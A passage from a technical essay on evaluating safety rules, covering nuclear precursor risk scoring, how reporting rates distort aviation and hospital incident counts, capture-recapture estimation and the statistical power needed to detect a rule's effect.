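where $f$ is the yearly frequency of the initiating event, $t$ the time in years, and $C_1$ and $C_0$ the chances that the event leads to core damage with the equipment broken and with it in its normal state. A full analysis adds this up over all initiating events.

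Suppose that diesel A fails a test, and engineers find that it had been broken for 73 days, a fifth of a year. American plants lose outside power about 0.03 times a year, according to the data that Ayoub and colleagues use. The result is

$0.03 \times 0.2 \times (0.0005 - 0.00001) \approx 0.000003$

or 3 in a million. Had the plant found the fault after nine days, the result would have been about 0.4 in a million.

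Subtracting $C_0$ keeps faults that add no risk from counting as precursors. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* uses a light bulb as an example. If analysts could pair any fault with a rupture of the reactor vessel, even a burned-out bulb in an office would count as a precursor. But the rupture would ruin the core whether or not the bulb worked, so the bulb adds nothing to the risk.

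Overlapping failures, which the NRC calls "windowed" events, can add more risk than either failure alone. Suppose the steam pump was also out of service for 10 of the 73 days that diesel A was out. During those 10 days, a power outage would have had a 1% chance of leading to core damage. The total ΔCDP rises from 3 to about 11 in a million, and most of it comes from the 10 days of overlap. The analyst also has to avoid counting maintenance twice, because the model already includes some time when equipment is out for servicing.

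If a reactor trips while equipment is already broken, the analyst does both calculations and uses the higher result. A second analyst checks the work. When the result is 100 in a million or more, the plant's owner also has 60 days to comment and can point out backup equipment or repairs that the analyst missed.

### The thresholds

The NRC counts broken equipment as a precursor if the ΔCDP is at least 1 in a million. For an initiating event, the threshold is either 1 in a million or the CCDP the same plant would have if it permanently lost both its normal supply of water for removing heat and the condenser that turns steam back into water, with all its safety equipment intact, whichever is higher. This rule has kept routine shutdowns out of the count since 1988.

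A precursor is "important" if its estimated probability of leading to disaster reaches 1 in 10,000, and "significant" if it reaches 1 in 1,000. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress. In 2002, for example, the Davis-Besse plant had a damaged reactor vessel lid and weaknesses in its emergency cooling, and the NRC's estimate for the combined problems was 6 in 1,000.

At Turkey Point in Florida in 1986, a relief valve stuck open after the reactor had tripped, and operators had to close its block valve. The NRC estimated the conditional core damage probability (CCDP) at 1 in 1,000.

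### From 165 reports to 10 precursors

American plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. The first screening left 24 for analysis. Eight of these yielded nine precursors, because one report concerned a diesel generator failure that affected both reactors at the Susquehanna plant. Inspectors found a tenth precursor at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, where a diesel generator had failed a test. According to the NRC's description of the program, plants do not usually have to report the failure of one generator if they have another, which is probably why Waterford had filed no report.

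Six of the year's ten precursors involved diesel generators or their support equipment. Eight came from inspection findings, for which the NRC generally adopts the inspectors' risk estimate. Seven of those eight appear in Hunter's list only as "White", meaning at least 1 but less than 10 in a million. Anyone adding up the scores from that list would have to choose a value within that tenfold range for each of those seven.

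Unlike a precursor, an inspection finding also requires a mistake by the plant's owner. In 2023 a diesel generator failed at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, and the NRC eventually decided that the owner's performance was not to blame. Its analysts still calculated a risk of 10 in a million for one reactor and 5 in a million for the other, which an evaluator using only inspection findings would have missed.

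The most striking event excluded that year was also at Waterford. On 21 March 2024 a main transformer failed and caught fire, and the reactor tripped. The fire wrecked a second transformer, which cut outside power to half of the safety equipment, and a diesel generator took over. Too much water then flowed into the steam generators and cooled the reactor, lowering its pressure enough to trigger the emergency injection signal. Pressure recovered before any water was injected. The plant's fire brigade took 41 minutes to put out the fire.

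The NRC's analyst estimated the conditional core damage probability at 6 in a million. Waterford's own threshold for initiating events was 18 in a million, so the fire did not count as a precursor. A loss of outside power at the South Texas plant in July did count, although its estimate was only 4 in a million.

The thresholds are reasonable for choosing which events to analyze, but they make the yearly count harder to use for judging a rule. If a plant got better at responding to the loss of its normal water supply and condenser, its threshold could fall, and previously excluded events would count. An evaluator would do better to apply one fixed threshold to events at every plant, including events the program screened out.

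### Adding up the fleet

The scores can also give an estimate of core damage frequency for all the reactors together. Analysts add them up and divide by the reactor-years of operation:

core damage frequency $\approx \dfrac{1}{T} \sum_i \text{CCDP}_i$

Here $T$ is the number of reactor-years, and the sum includes the ΔCDPs of broken equipment. This is the earlier sum of frequencies times conditional probabilities, but it uses the events that occurred instead of long-run frequencies. If the scores over 1,000 reactor-years add up to 0.01, the estimate is one core damage accident per 100,000 reactor-years.

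A few events usually dominate the total. Of the 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, two accounted for about 65% of the risk, according to Hunter. The NRC has acknowledged that the same sum can come from many minor contributors or from one or two major ones. An evaluator should therefore report the largest scores separately and check whether the conclusion holds without them.

The first estimate, based on precursors from 1969 to 1979, was 2.3 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. In 1982 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, replied that this was thirty times too high. INPO objected that the event trees did not adequately reflect real equipment, which was a fair criticism of such early models. But as the NRC explained in a letter (1983), INPO also added reactor-years up to 1982 without adding the precursors from those years, and it gave credit for repairs made after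 the accidents. Adding only the reactor-years lowers the estimate whether or not the reactors became safer. Crediting the repairs turns the estimate into one of how dangerous the repaired reactors would be in future, instead of the danger from 1969 to 1979.

### Why the sum can be too high

The most serious problem with the sum is double counting. If we scored every loss of the grid at the imaginary plant over a very long period, the average score ought to be 10 in a million, because that is the true chance of core damage per outage.

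| What happened in the outage | Chance | CCDP | Contribution to the average, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel A worked | 0.98 | 0.00001 | 9.8 |
| A failed, B worked | 0.018 | 0.0005 | 9.0 |
| Both diesels failed, steam pump worked | 0.0019 | 0.005 | 9.5 |
| Diesels and pump failed, crew restored power | 0.00009 | 0.1 | 9.0 |
| Core damage | 0.00001 | 1 | 10.0 |
| **All outages** | **1** | | **47.3** |

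The average is almost five times the true value. Each row by itself gives roughly the right answer, because each measures the same path to core damage from a different point along it. Adding the rows counts that path five times. Including broken diesels that the plant finds in tests would count it again.

The excess is less regular in a short record. The bad events in the lower rows may not occur for decades, so the sum stays fairly close to the truth for a long time and then jumps when one does. The program's thresholds also exclude some of the milder events.

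The last row shows why it is a mistake to score an actual accident as 1 and add it to the rest. Dividing accidents by reactor-years gives a fair, if very imprecise, estimate when we count only accidents, but the estimate is too high if the sum also includes near misses on the same path. Another reason, according to Wheatley and colleagues, is that the same circumstances would not always lead to core damage. The relief valve at Three Mile Island, for instance, might have closed.

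The effect is large in their U.S. figures. Across 4,300 reactor-years, Three Mile Island adds 2.3 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years to the estimate, while all the other precursors together add about 2.5. The NRC leaves the accident off its list of significant precursors because it ended in core damage.

Outdated models can also push scores up, because leaving out a working backup makes an event look closer to disaster than it was. In the early 1990s, American plants had added backup equipment and emergency procedures that the program's basic models did not yet include, according to the NRC's *Transmittal of Preliminary ASP Analysis of Palo Verde 2 Event*.

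We can avoid double counting by scoring each path at only one stage. For the imaginary plant, we could give every outage a score of 10 in a million, whatever happened afterwards. The average would then be right if the failure probabilities were right. But we would be ignoring the evidence on whether they are right, so a better estimator would also use the record of how often the diesels started and failed to start.

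Cooke and Goossens, Bier, and Abramson have proposed alternatives to the simple sum. A conference paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, compared the three alternatives with the sum on precursors from 1990 to 1993 to find out how much the upward bias matters in practice. Nobody knows the true core damage frequency, so the comparison could only show how far the estimators differ from each other. The argument that the sum is biased has to come from theory, as in the table above.

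When judging a rule, the size of the bias matters less than whether the bias changes. If the sum is five times too high both before and after the rule, the ratio between the two periods is still correct. But a rule that adds a safeguard also adds a row to the table, which can change the bias. Suppose the imaginary plant gets a third source of power that fails 10% of the time. The true risk falls tenfold, from 10 to 1 in a million, but the average score falls only 8.4-fold, from 47 to 5.6, so the sum would slightly understate the benefit.

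### Why the sum can be too low

Even the NRC's detailed models leave out some accident paths. Citing an NRC review, Wheatley and colleagues report that the agency's models missed about 30% of the American precursors of non-negligible significance between 2000 and 2010.

When an event does not fit the model, analysts can change the model and then score the event, so this figure does not mean that the sum was 30% too low. Being able to correct the model this way is one of the best reasons to have a precursor program. The figure is more worrying for paths that have not yet produced an event. If nearly a third of the precursors that occurred were missing from the models, the models probably lack other paths too, and analysts cannot score a path they don't know about.

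Some events never received a score. Sattison reports that in 1990 the program identified 28 precursors and set aside another 53 potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyse or information was missing. By 1997 no such events remained. An evaluator comparing the sums from those two years would have to consider how much risk the 53 unscored events carried.

Analysts can also miss overlapping failures. They search a plant's reports from at most the year before the event. Since many single failures go unreported, the reports will not always show that a second piece of equipment was broken at the same time. Inspection reports and conversations with NRC regional staff provide only some of the missing information.

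*Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* makes a more general argument that standard estimates are too low. Risk studies usually assume that a plant's protections are as likely to be down when an initiating event arrives as at any other time. Without this assumption, the formula has an extra term:

core damage frequency $= \lambda q + c$

where $\lambda$ is the frequency of initiating events, $q$ the share of time that the protections are down, and $c$ the covariance between the protections being down and the rate at which initiating events arrive. Standard studies leave out $c$. It is positive if trouble tends to come when the protections are down, or brings them down. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the tsunami washed away 12 of the 13 emergency diesel generators.

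At the imaginary plant, both diesels fail in 1 of every 500 ordinary outages. Suppose that one outage in a hundred comes from a flood, which drowns both of them half the time. The average failure rate is then

$0.99 \times 0.002 + 0.01 \times 0.5 \approx 0.007$

or three and a half times what routine tests of the diesels would suggest.

The paper argues that $c$ can never be negative, since no initiating event makes broken equipment work again, and that historical data cannot show how large it is. The first claim seems too strong. If operators postpone maintenance when a storm is forecast, their equipment will be in better condition during storms than on an average day. Analysts can also model the dependencies they know about. For example, an earthquake can cut the power and damage the plant at the same time, and by the end of 2017 the NRC had added earthquakes to all its plant models. The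 paper's concern still applies to dependencies nobody has modelled.

We have no reason to expect the errors in the two directions to cancel. We can calculate the double counting from the event tree, and at the imaginary plant it could not exceed a factor of about five for outages. There is no similar limit on the error from paths missing from the tree. The sum is more reliable for comparing two periods at the same plants, with the same model, than for estimating how often a reactor will melt down.

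### What another field would need

The nuclear program began with simple models. Its first event trees covered two types of reactor and only four initiating events: the loss of the main water supply, the loss of outside power, a small leak of coolant and a broken steam line. Analysts wrote extra trees for events that did not fit. Ayoub and colleagues built a generic model for one of these reactor types with 11 event trees and 249 basic events, about a hundredth of the number of basic events in some full plant models. They report that its results agree well with those of detailed studies. Analysts in a new field could therefore start with a crude model if they needed only the order of magnitude.

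It would still need a clear definition of the disaster. Nuclear engineers, for example, commonly count an accident as core damage if 1% of the core melts. It would also need an agreed list of the paths to that disaster and the safeguards along each one, which nobody yet has for AI. Sattison recommends treating any notable event that does not fit the list as a sign that the model may be inadequate.

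Failure probabilities are probably harder to get than event trees. The first precursor study estimated them by dividing the number of equipment failures by the number of times that plants had tested or used the equipment. To do this, a field needs records of tests and uses as well as failures. It also needs enough similar installations to pool their data, because safeguards rarely fail at any single plant.

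The reports need enough detail for an outsider to reconstruct the event, and analysts must be able to ask the company follow-up questions. Sattison warns that trade secrets and fear of the consequences can prevent this. He also wants the same team to apply the same criteria every year. When the NRC added earthquakes to its models, it kept their contribution separate from the rest of each score so analysts could still compare new events with old ones. The people who score events should not also license the plants. In 1998 the NRC's commissioners moved the program to the agency's research office on the condition that it stay independent of licensing.

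A field that has a list of its safeguards but doesn't know how likely each is to fail can still rank events by how many safeguards were left. This would help it decide which events to investigate first. But an event that left one reliable safeguard may be less dangerous than an event that left three poor ones, and nobody can identify such cases without failure probabilities.

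## Separating fewer events from fewer reports

The calculations so far start from a list of events, but regulators know only about the events that somebody noticed and reported. In 2025, staff at skeyes, Belgium's air traffic control company, filed 2,029 event reports, 20 times as many as 15 years earlier. The company attributes the growth to its safety culture in *More reporting, reflecting a safety culture well anchored*. That explanation is more plausible than a twentyfold increase in danger. If reporting habits can change a count this much, they can also hide a safety rule's effect on the number of events.

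### Reports, events and reporting propensity

Reporting propensity is the share of events that occur which are detected and reported. If every report describes a different, real event, then

reports = events × reporting propensity

A new safety rule often changes both how many events occur and how likely each one is to be reported. It usually defines the event more clearly, trains staff to recognize it and obliges them to report it. It may also require new sensors or punish the people responsible. These changes tend to take effect at about the same time as the safety measure itself, so we cannot tell from timing alone whether the number of events changed or the reporting did.

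| | Events | Reporting propensity | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any rule | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| A rule that works and encourages reporting | 70 | 60% | 42 |
| A rule that fails and punishes whoever reports | 120 | 25% | 30 |

The successful rule looks useless, because reports rise by 5%. The failed rule appears to have cut events by a quarter.

To compare two periods, let $R$ be the number of reports, $N$ the number of events and $q$ the reporting propensity, with 0 for before the rule and 1 for after. Then

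$\dfrac{N_1}{N_0} = \dfrac{R_1 / R_0}{q_1 / q_0}$

For the successful rule this is 1.05 divided by 1.5, or 0.7. An evaluator rarely knows $q$ in either period but needs only the ratio between the two values, and sometimes a limit on that ratio is enough. For example, if reports rose by 5% and reporting propensity rose by more than 5%, events must have fallen.

### How fear changes a count

In 1998 the pilots of a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned their takeoff in poor visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when they saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. Dutch prosecutors brought a case against three air traffic controllers. The court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Julian Moxon reported in *Flight International* that controllers afterwards filed half as many incident reports as before. The case may have made some controllers more careful, but it is unlikely to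 have halved their mistakes.

Reporting also fell in Denmark, without a prosecution. In 1997 the country's freedom of information law forced the aviation authority to reveal what was in its occurrence reports. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*. A safety rule introduced in Denmark in 1997 would have looked very successful if judged by the number of reports, even if it had prevented nothing.

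### Air traffic control errors in the United States

An operational error occurs when a controller lets two aircraft come closer than the rules allow. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recorded 1,234 such errors in fiscal year 2009 and 1,887 in 2010, an increase of 53%. The agency attributed most of the increase to better reporting. It had a new program, ATSAP, in which controllers could report their own mistakes without punishment, and new software, TARP, which detected errors around airports.

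In *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013), the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General doubted that better reporting explained the rise in recorded errors. Its auditors examined the en route centres, which control aircraft at high altitude and had used automatic detection for years. Better reporting should have made little difference there, but errors still rose 39%, from 353 to 489.

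Errors at the facilities that guide aircraft toward and away from airports rose by 86%. Many of these facilities had relied on controllers to report their own errors, so better reporting could explain the larger rise. But 147 of the new errors were landings in Southern California. A waiver had allowed aircraft there to land closer together than usual, until the FAA's safety oversight office revoked it and reclassified the landings as errors.

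Outside the en route centres, and excluding the reclassified landings, errors rose from 881 to 1,251, or 42%, close to the 39% rise at the en route centres. The rate of errors in the two most serious categories, where aircraft kept less than 75% of the required separation, rose by 36%. These figures suggest that real errors rose by around 40% and that better reporting added little to the recorded increase.

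The auditors concluded only that part of the rise was real. Better tools for replaying radar and voice recordings had made errors easier to confirm, and the FAA had become stricter about controllers who failed to correct a pilot who repeated an instruction wrongly. Both changes could have raised the count at the en route centres too.

Officials' decisions about what to count also affected the totals. In August 2011 an airliner broke down at Charlotte, North Carolina, with part of it inside the protected area around a runway, and controllers cleared 157 takeoffs and landings past it. The FAA first classified these as runway incursions, then reclassified them as non-events. If it had counted them, the 2011 total would have risen by about 9% instead of staying almost flat.

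At Dallas/Fort Worth, managers deliberately misclassified controllers' errors as pilots' errors or non-events. Investigators uncovered this in 2005 and again in 2008.

The FAA changed its reporting procedures again in January 2012. The Washington Times (2013) reported that the inspector general's office estimated errors would reach about 2,500 that fiscal year but warned that incomplete data made an exact count impossible. By then an evaluator could no longer compare the totals with those of 2009.

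### Occurrence reports under Regulation 376/2014

The European Union set out to make people more likely to report aviation occurrences. Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, widened the duty to report, required voluntary reporting systems and protected people who report. The central European database received just over 200,000 reports in 2015 and 291,458 in 2019.

The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) used an interrupted time series to estimate how many reports there would have been without the Regulation. Consultants fitted a model to data from 2009 to 2015 and projected it to 2019 using actual traffic growth. Reports rose well above the projection, which the Commission considers a success because the Regulation was meant to produce more reports.

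The comparison makes it unlikely that traffic alone caused the rise. The model predicts the number of reports, which would exceed the projection if there were more air traffic incidents or if people were more willing to report them, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

The evaluation is less consistent about accidents. It states that no firm conclusion is possible on whether the Regulation reduced them, but also that the Regulation contributed to the reduction "to some extent". The first statement is better supported, because the accident rate had been falling since 2014, before the Regulation applied, and other safety measures were in force at the same time.

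An evaluator cannot easily use the European data to separate changes in events from changes in reporting either, because most member states do not distinguish mandatory from voluntary reports in their databases. If they did, we could check whether the increase in reports came mainly from voluntary ones, as we would expect if people had become more willing to report.

### Whether a hospital with more reports is more dangerous

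Health care regulators face the same problem when they compare hospitals. England's National Health Service set up a national database of patient safety incidents in 2003, which became the largest in the world. According to *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety*, regulators examine hospitals' reporting rates to assess their relative safety. An inquiry into failings at one hospital was incredulous that comparing hospitals by their incident reports was not already routine.

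Suppose one hospital has 1,000 incidents and its staff report 20% of them, while another of the same size has 600 and its staff report 50%. The second hospital is safer, but it files 300 reports and the first files only 200. With different reporting rates, the more dangerous hospital could file more reports, so the count alone doesn't show which hospital is safer.

To find out which is more common, researchers need a measure of harm that does not depend on staff reports. Reviewers could read a random sample of patient records at each hospital, without knowing its reporting rate, and count the injuries that treatment caused. Death rates are easier to obtain, but they depend heavily on how ill the patients were on arrival. Even a clear result from comparing hospitals would not show what a rise in reports means at a single hospital after a new rule.

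### Automatic detection that stays the same

The en route centres are useful for checking the FAA's explanation because machines detected errors there both before and after the change. The evaluator still has to assume that the sensors, alarm thresholds and human review of alarms stayed the same.

The number of recorded events depends partly on human review, which is easy to overlook. The FAA's staff investigated a TARP alert only if the aircraft had kept less than 70% of the required separation. Raising that limit to 80% would increase the count even if aircraft flew no closer together. In 2012 the agency also moved investigations from more than 300 local facilities to three regional offices with 16 investigators, while expecting 600 to 900 additional reports a day to review. If reviews fell behind, the count could drop and look like an improvement in safety.

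If the regulator keeps the raw radar data, an evaluator can avoid much of this by running the same version of the software on both periods. That does not work if the rule itself requires the equipment that detects the events, as with some cockpit warning systems, because there may be no record from before the rule.

### Events too serious to hide

An evaluator can also count only events that people would have reported both before and after the rule changed. Nobody can conceal a mid-air collision, and a refinery would struggle to conceal a large fire. If people report nearly all such events in both periods, a change in the number of reports reflects a change in the number of events.

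This requires the definition of "serious" to stay the same. Serious aviation incidents in Europe peaked in 2016, but the Commission attributes this to changes in classification. The definition also has to reflect danger. The FAA ranked errors by how close the aircraft came. If they kept more than 66% of the required separation, its risk process could miss the error even when an automatic cockpit warning had prevented a collision. Controllers and managers told the auditors that such cases were high-risk whatever the distance, because the controller had already failed to keep the aircraft apart.

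The main drawback is a smaller sample. Errors in the FAA's most serious category rose from 37 in 2009 to 43 in 2010, a difference chance could easily produce.

### The ratio of minor to severe reports

When people become more willing to report, reports of minor events usually increase most, because those events were the easiest to leave out before. A rising ratio of minor to severe reports is therefore a sign of better reporting. To estimate from this ratio how much reporting improved, the evaluator must assume that the true ratio of minor to severe events did not change and that severe events were equally likely to be recorded in both periods.

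Suppose that reports of minor events rise from 400 to 450 while reports of severe events fall from 20 to 15. The ratio of minor to severe reports rises from 20 to 30, so under these assumptions the probability that a minor event is reported rose by half. Since minor reports grew by a factor of only 1.125, the true number of minor events fell by a quarter (1.125 / 1.5 = 0.75). This matches the fall in severe events because we assumed that both kinds change in proportion. We can therefore use the ratio to estimate the change in reporting, but the estimate of the change in safety still depends on the fall from 20 severe events to 15.

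The true ratio may also have changed, since good safety rules often work by changing it.

Using the ratio as a target is worse. From 2011 the FAA aimed for at most 20 high-risk events per 1,000 losses of separation, and that year it had 24.5. If controllers had reported 25% more of the lower-risk events, the rate would have fallen to 19.7 and the agency would have met its target without reducing the number of high-risk events.

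### Random audits of logs

Audits can directly measure the share of events that get reported. An auditor picks random hours of radar recordings, finds every loss of separation in them, and checks how many are in the official database. The sample has to come from the recordings because checking filed reports can expose misclassification, as at Dallas, but can't reveal events that nobody reported.

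If the auditor finds 12 errors and the database contains 5 of them, the estimated reporting propensity is 42%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 72%, which is too wide to be useful. If the auditor finds 120 errors and the database contains 50, the interval narrows to about 33% to 51%. Audits of rare events are therefore expensive, and an auditor may have to concentrate on busy hours and weight the results accordingly.

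The method assumes that the log is complete and that auditors apply the same standard in both periods. The log may be incomplete if staff can switch off the recorder, and the auditors' standard may shift if they know which hours were recorded after the rule took effect and expect it to have worked.

### Capture-recapture

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. An evaluator can estimate the total number of events in the same way from two incomplete lists.

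Suppose that controllers voluntarily report 60 errors, software detects 80, and 30 are on both lists. Controllers reported 30 of the 80 that the software found, or 37.5%. If they reported the same share of all errors, the total is

$\dfrac{60 \times 80}{30} = 160$

The two lists together contain 110 different errors, and about 50 more are on neither list, for an estimated total of about 160. The 95% range for that total, accounting only for chance, is roughly 130 to 190.

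The key assumption is that the lists are independent, meaning that an error on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other. This often fails because some errors are more conspicuous than others. The following invented case gives exactly the same totals:

| Type of error | True number | Reported voluntarily | Detected by software | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 50 | 30 | 40 | 24 |
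| Subtle | 200 | 30 | 40 | 6 |
| **All** | **250** | **60** | **80** | **30** |

The formula still gives 160, although there were 250 errors. The overlap is too large because conspicuous errors are more likely to appear on both lists. If the evaluator can sort the errors by type and apply the formula to each type, it gives the correct totals of 50 and 200. In practice, some differences between errors will remain unknown, and the estimate will usually still be too low.

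The estimate can also be too high. Suppose there are 160 errors and the software detects 80. Controllers report 30 of the 80 it missed but only 10 of the 80 it caught, because they see no point in reporting what the software has already recorded. The estimate is then 40 × 80 / 10 = 320, twice the true number. Missed matches between the two lists also raise the estimate. In the first example, missing five of the 30 matches would raise it from 160 to 192.

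The FAA had two suitable lists but never reconciled them, as far as the DOT Office of Inspector General knew. The agency assumed that TARP had caught virtually every loss of separation in the voluntary reports. The auditors doubted this, and some airports had equipment that TARP could not work with. The auditors also found that about half of all voluntary event reports were missing from the FAA's official database. Some of those reports described only potential losses of separation, so the official count was not necessarily half the true one.

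An evaluator judging a rule can tolerate some dependence between the lists if it stays the same, because an estimate that is a third too low in both years still gives the right percentage change. But a rule that changes who reports, or why, will often change the dependence too.

### What immunity does to the record

After reports halved in the late 1990s, Denmark passed a law in 2001 that made reporting compulsory and promised reporters immunity. A pilot or controller who reports an incident within 72 hours escapes prosecution and discipline, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*. The immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The reports are exempt from the freedom of information law, and revealing a reporter's identity is an offence. Failing to report an incident can lead to a fine.

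Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) states that, within two years, reports of operational incidents had risen by more than 75% compared with the old system. The authority was also receiving a substantial number of air traffic reports of a kind it had not seen before. Dekker and Laursen also found large increases in reporting wherever systems had become confidential.

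Regulators have good reason to want this information, but it makes a before-and-after comparison unreliable. If a safety rule introduced in Denmark that same month had cut true incidents by 40%, a 75% rise in the likelihood that each incident was reported would still have left reports 5% higher than before.

The Danish terms would also complicate capture-recapture. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller keeps immunity by reporting it too. Controllers therefore have the strongest reason to report the incidents that pilots are likely to report. An evaluator who treated pilots' and controllers' reports as independent lists would underestimate the number of incidents, because the lists would overlap more than independent ones.

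Granting immunity may disrupt the report count only briefly. Denmark received 3,617 reports in 2002 and, by Christensen's figures, averaged about 3,700 a year up to March 2007. A regulator could grant immunity, wait for the count to settle, and then introduce the safety rule.

Reports of one kind of event can change even when the total stays steady. In autumn 2002 the Danish authority ran a campaign against runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it should not be. Recorded incursions among private pilots rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 31 in 2004, 18 in 2005 and 9 in 2006. Christensen presents this as a gradual improvement. The initial rise probably came from pilots learning what an incursion was and that they had to report it. The later fall may reflect fewer incursions, or pilots may have lost interest in reporting them once the campaign was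 over.

Confidentiality makes reports harder to check. By the end of 2011, the FAA had collected more than 41,000 confidential reports from controllers through ATSAP. About half of the event reports were missing from its official records, and the FAA accepted these without verifying them (AINonline, *Inspector General Says ATSAP Needs Work*, 2012). Matching a report with a radar recording requires the time and place, which may be enough to identify the controller. An independent body could do the matching and pass on only the totals.

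### Records to start before a rule takes effect

Most of these remedies need data from before the rule, which nobody can collect afterwards. A regulator should therefore start collecting data at least a year before announcing the rule, since companies may change their behaviour once it is announced.

- Keep raw sensor data, along with the software and thresholds that turn them into events, so that an evaluator can process both periods in the same way.
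- Audit a random sample of activity to measure reporting propensity, and repeat the audit by the same method after the rule.
- Record the time, place and equipment involved in every event, so that an independent body can match reports from different sources.
- When a definition changes, classify events under both the old and new versions for a year or more. This matters for any long series, such as American reactor reports, whose rules changed in 1984.
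- Record exposure in the same units throughout.
- Keep a dated list of anything that could affect reporting, such as a prosecution, a new form, a training course, a bonus or a cut in the number of investigators.
- Save a dated copy of the database every year. EASA's *Annual Safety Review 2014*, from the EU's aviation safety agency, put the European total at 953,633 reports at the end of 2014. The Commission later gave 1,125,264 for the same date, 18% more. If late reports explain the gap, a recent year will always look better than an old one until its remaining reports arrive.

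## Checking whether there are enough events to detect an effect

Even when every event is reported accurately, the number of events varies by chance. If an evaluator sees fewer events after a rule, they need to know how large a fall chance alone could produce, and if they see no change, they need to know whether the record was long enough to reveal one.

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. Suppose a rule halves the true rate of an event that used to happen ten times a year, and an evaluator compares the year before the rule with the year after. A standard test would detect the fall only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the evaluator would report no significant change even though the rule had worked.

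The simplest power calculations assume that the exposure is known, and that events are independent and occur at a steady rate within each period. The last two assumptions mean that counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its average. A count that averages 100 therefore typically differs from that average by about 10, or 10%, while a count that averages 4 differs by about 2, or 50%.

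### When no event has occurred

Some records contain no events at all. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, we set the chance of such a record, $e^{-\lambda T}$, to 5%, with $T$ now standing for exposure:

$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05$, so $\lambda = \dfrac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \dfrac{3}{T}$

If an event has not occurred in n trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on its risk is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication. After 300 operations without one, a surgeon can rule out only a risk above about 1%, with 95% confidence.

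It would take 30,000 reactor-years without an accident to show from operating experience alone that the core damage frequency is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. In 2018 Wheatley and colleagues estimated the world's experience at 15,000 reactor-years, and that record includes five core melts.

The bound is deliberately pessimistic, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several bounds compounds the pessimism. Suppose two independent safeguards have each worked in 300 tests out of 300. The rule of three puts each failure probability below 1%, and multiplying the two bounds puts the chance that both fail below 1 in 10,000. But if both true probabilities were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in all 600 tests would be about 0.24%, far below the 5% used to set each bound.

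A low bound after a rule also says little about the rule unless we know that the rate used to be higher.

### Comparing two periods

The variance of a Poisson count depends on its average, which makes it awkward to compare two counts directly. Taking square roots mostly fixes this, because the square root of a Poisson count has a variance close to 1/4 unless the average is very small. *A mathematical framework for raw counts of single-cell RNA-seq data analysis* (2020) uses this property for measurements of gene activity.

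Let $\mu_0$ be the expected number of events before the rule and $\mu_1$ the expected number after it, with equal exposure. The difference between the two square roots has a variance of 1/4 + 1/4, or 1/2, and so a standard deviation of about 0.71. A two-sided 5% test calls the difference significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard deviations, or about 1.39. For the observed difference to pass that mark 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard deviations larger:

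$\sqrt{\mu_0} - \sqrt{\mu_1} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times 0.71 \approx 1.98$

If the rule multiplies the rate by $r$, then $\mu_1 = r\mu_0$, and

$\mu_0 = \dfrac{3.92}{(1 - \sqrt{r})^2}$

| True fall in the rate | Events needed before | Events expected after |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 16 | 4 |
| 50% | 46 | 23 |
| 30% | 147 | 103 |
| 20% | 352 | 282 |
| 10% | 1,490 | 1,341 |

Small effects are expensive to detect. A fall of 10% takes about four times as many events as a fall of 20%.

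In *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates*, Gu, Ng and colleagues derived sample sizes for several other tests. With the same error rates, two of their formulas require 47 and 49 events before the rule to detect a halving of the event rate, and 353 and 355 to detect a 20% fall. The choice of test matters more when counts are small. In their simulations, the traditional exact test produced false alarms less often than the intended 5%, which reduced its power. A test that adds 3/8 to each count before taking the square root kept the rate close to 5%.

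One example comes from a study of heart disease in women after menopause. There were 60 cases among women who did not take hormones and 30 among women who did, over similar numbers of person-years. The square roots of these counts differ by 2.27, well above the threshold of 1.39, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Yet randomised trials later found that the hormones did not protect women's hearts. Other differences between two groups, or between two periods, can distort a comparison even when there are enough events.

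A long record after a rule cannot fully make up for a short one before it. Even if we watched long enough afterwards to know the new rate exactly, we would still need about 23 events from before the rule to detect that the rate had halved.

The evaluator should also specify the date of the expected change in advance. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) describes 1,000 simulated data sets in which the rate rose by two-thirds halfway through, from about 38 events in the first half to 63 in the second. A Poisson test that searched for the date of the change detected the change in 50% of the data sets. By the square-root formula, an evaluator who knew the date would have detected it in about 70%. A search that treated the transformed counts as normally distributed detected it in only 20%, because such sparse data sometimes produced large false signals and the test needed a higher threshold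 to exclude them.

### What 95 reactors can show

The United States has 95 operating reactors, counting Palisades in Michigan, which had yet to restart, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. If each has a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, we would expect one accident across the fleet about every 105 years. Collecting 46 accidents would take about 4,800 years, and we would then need to observe the fleet for another 4,800 years under the new rule.

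Precursors averaged 7.4 a year from 2015 to 2024. At that rate, detecting a halving would take about six years of data before a rule and six years after it. Detecting a 20% fall would take 48 years of data on each side, longer than most rules or reactor designs stay the same.

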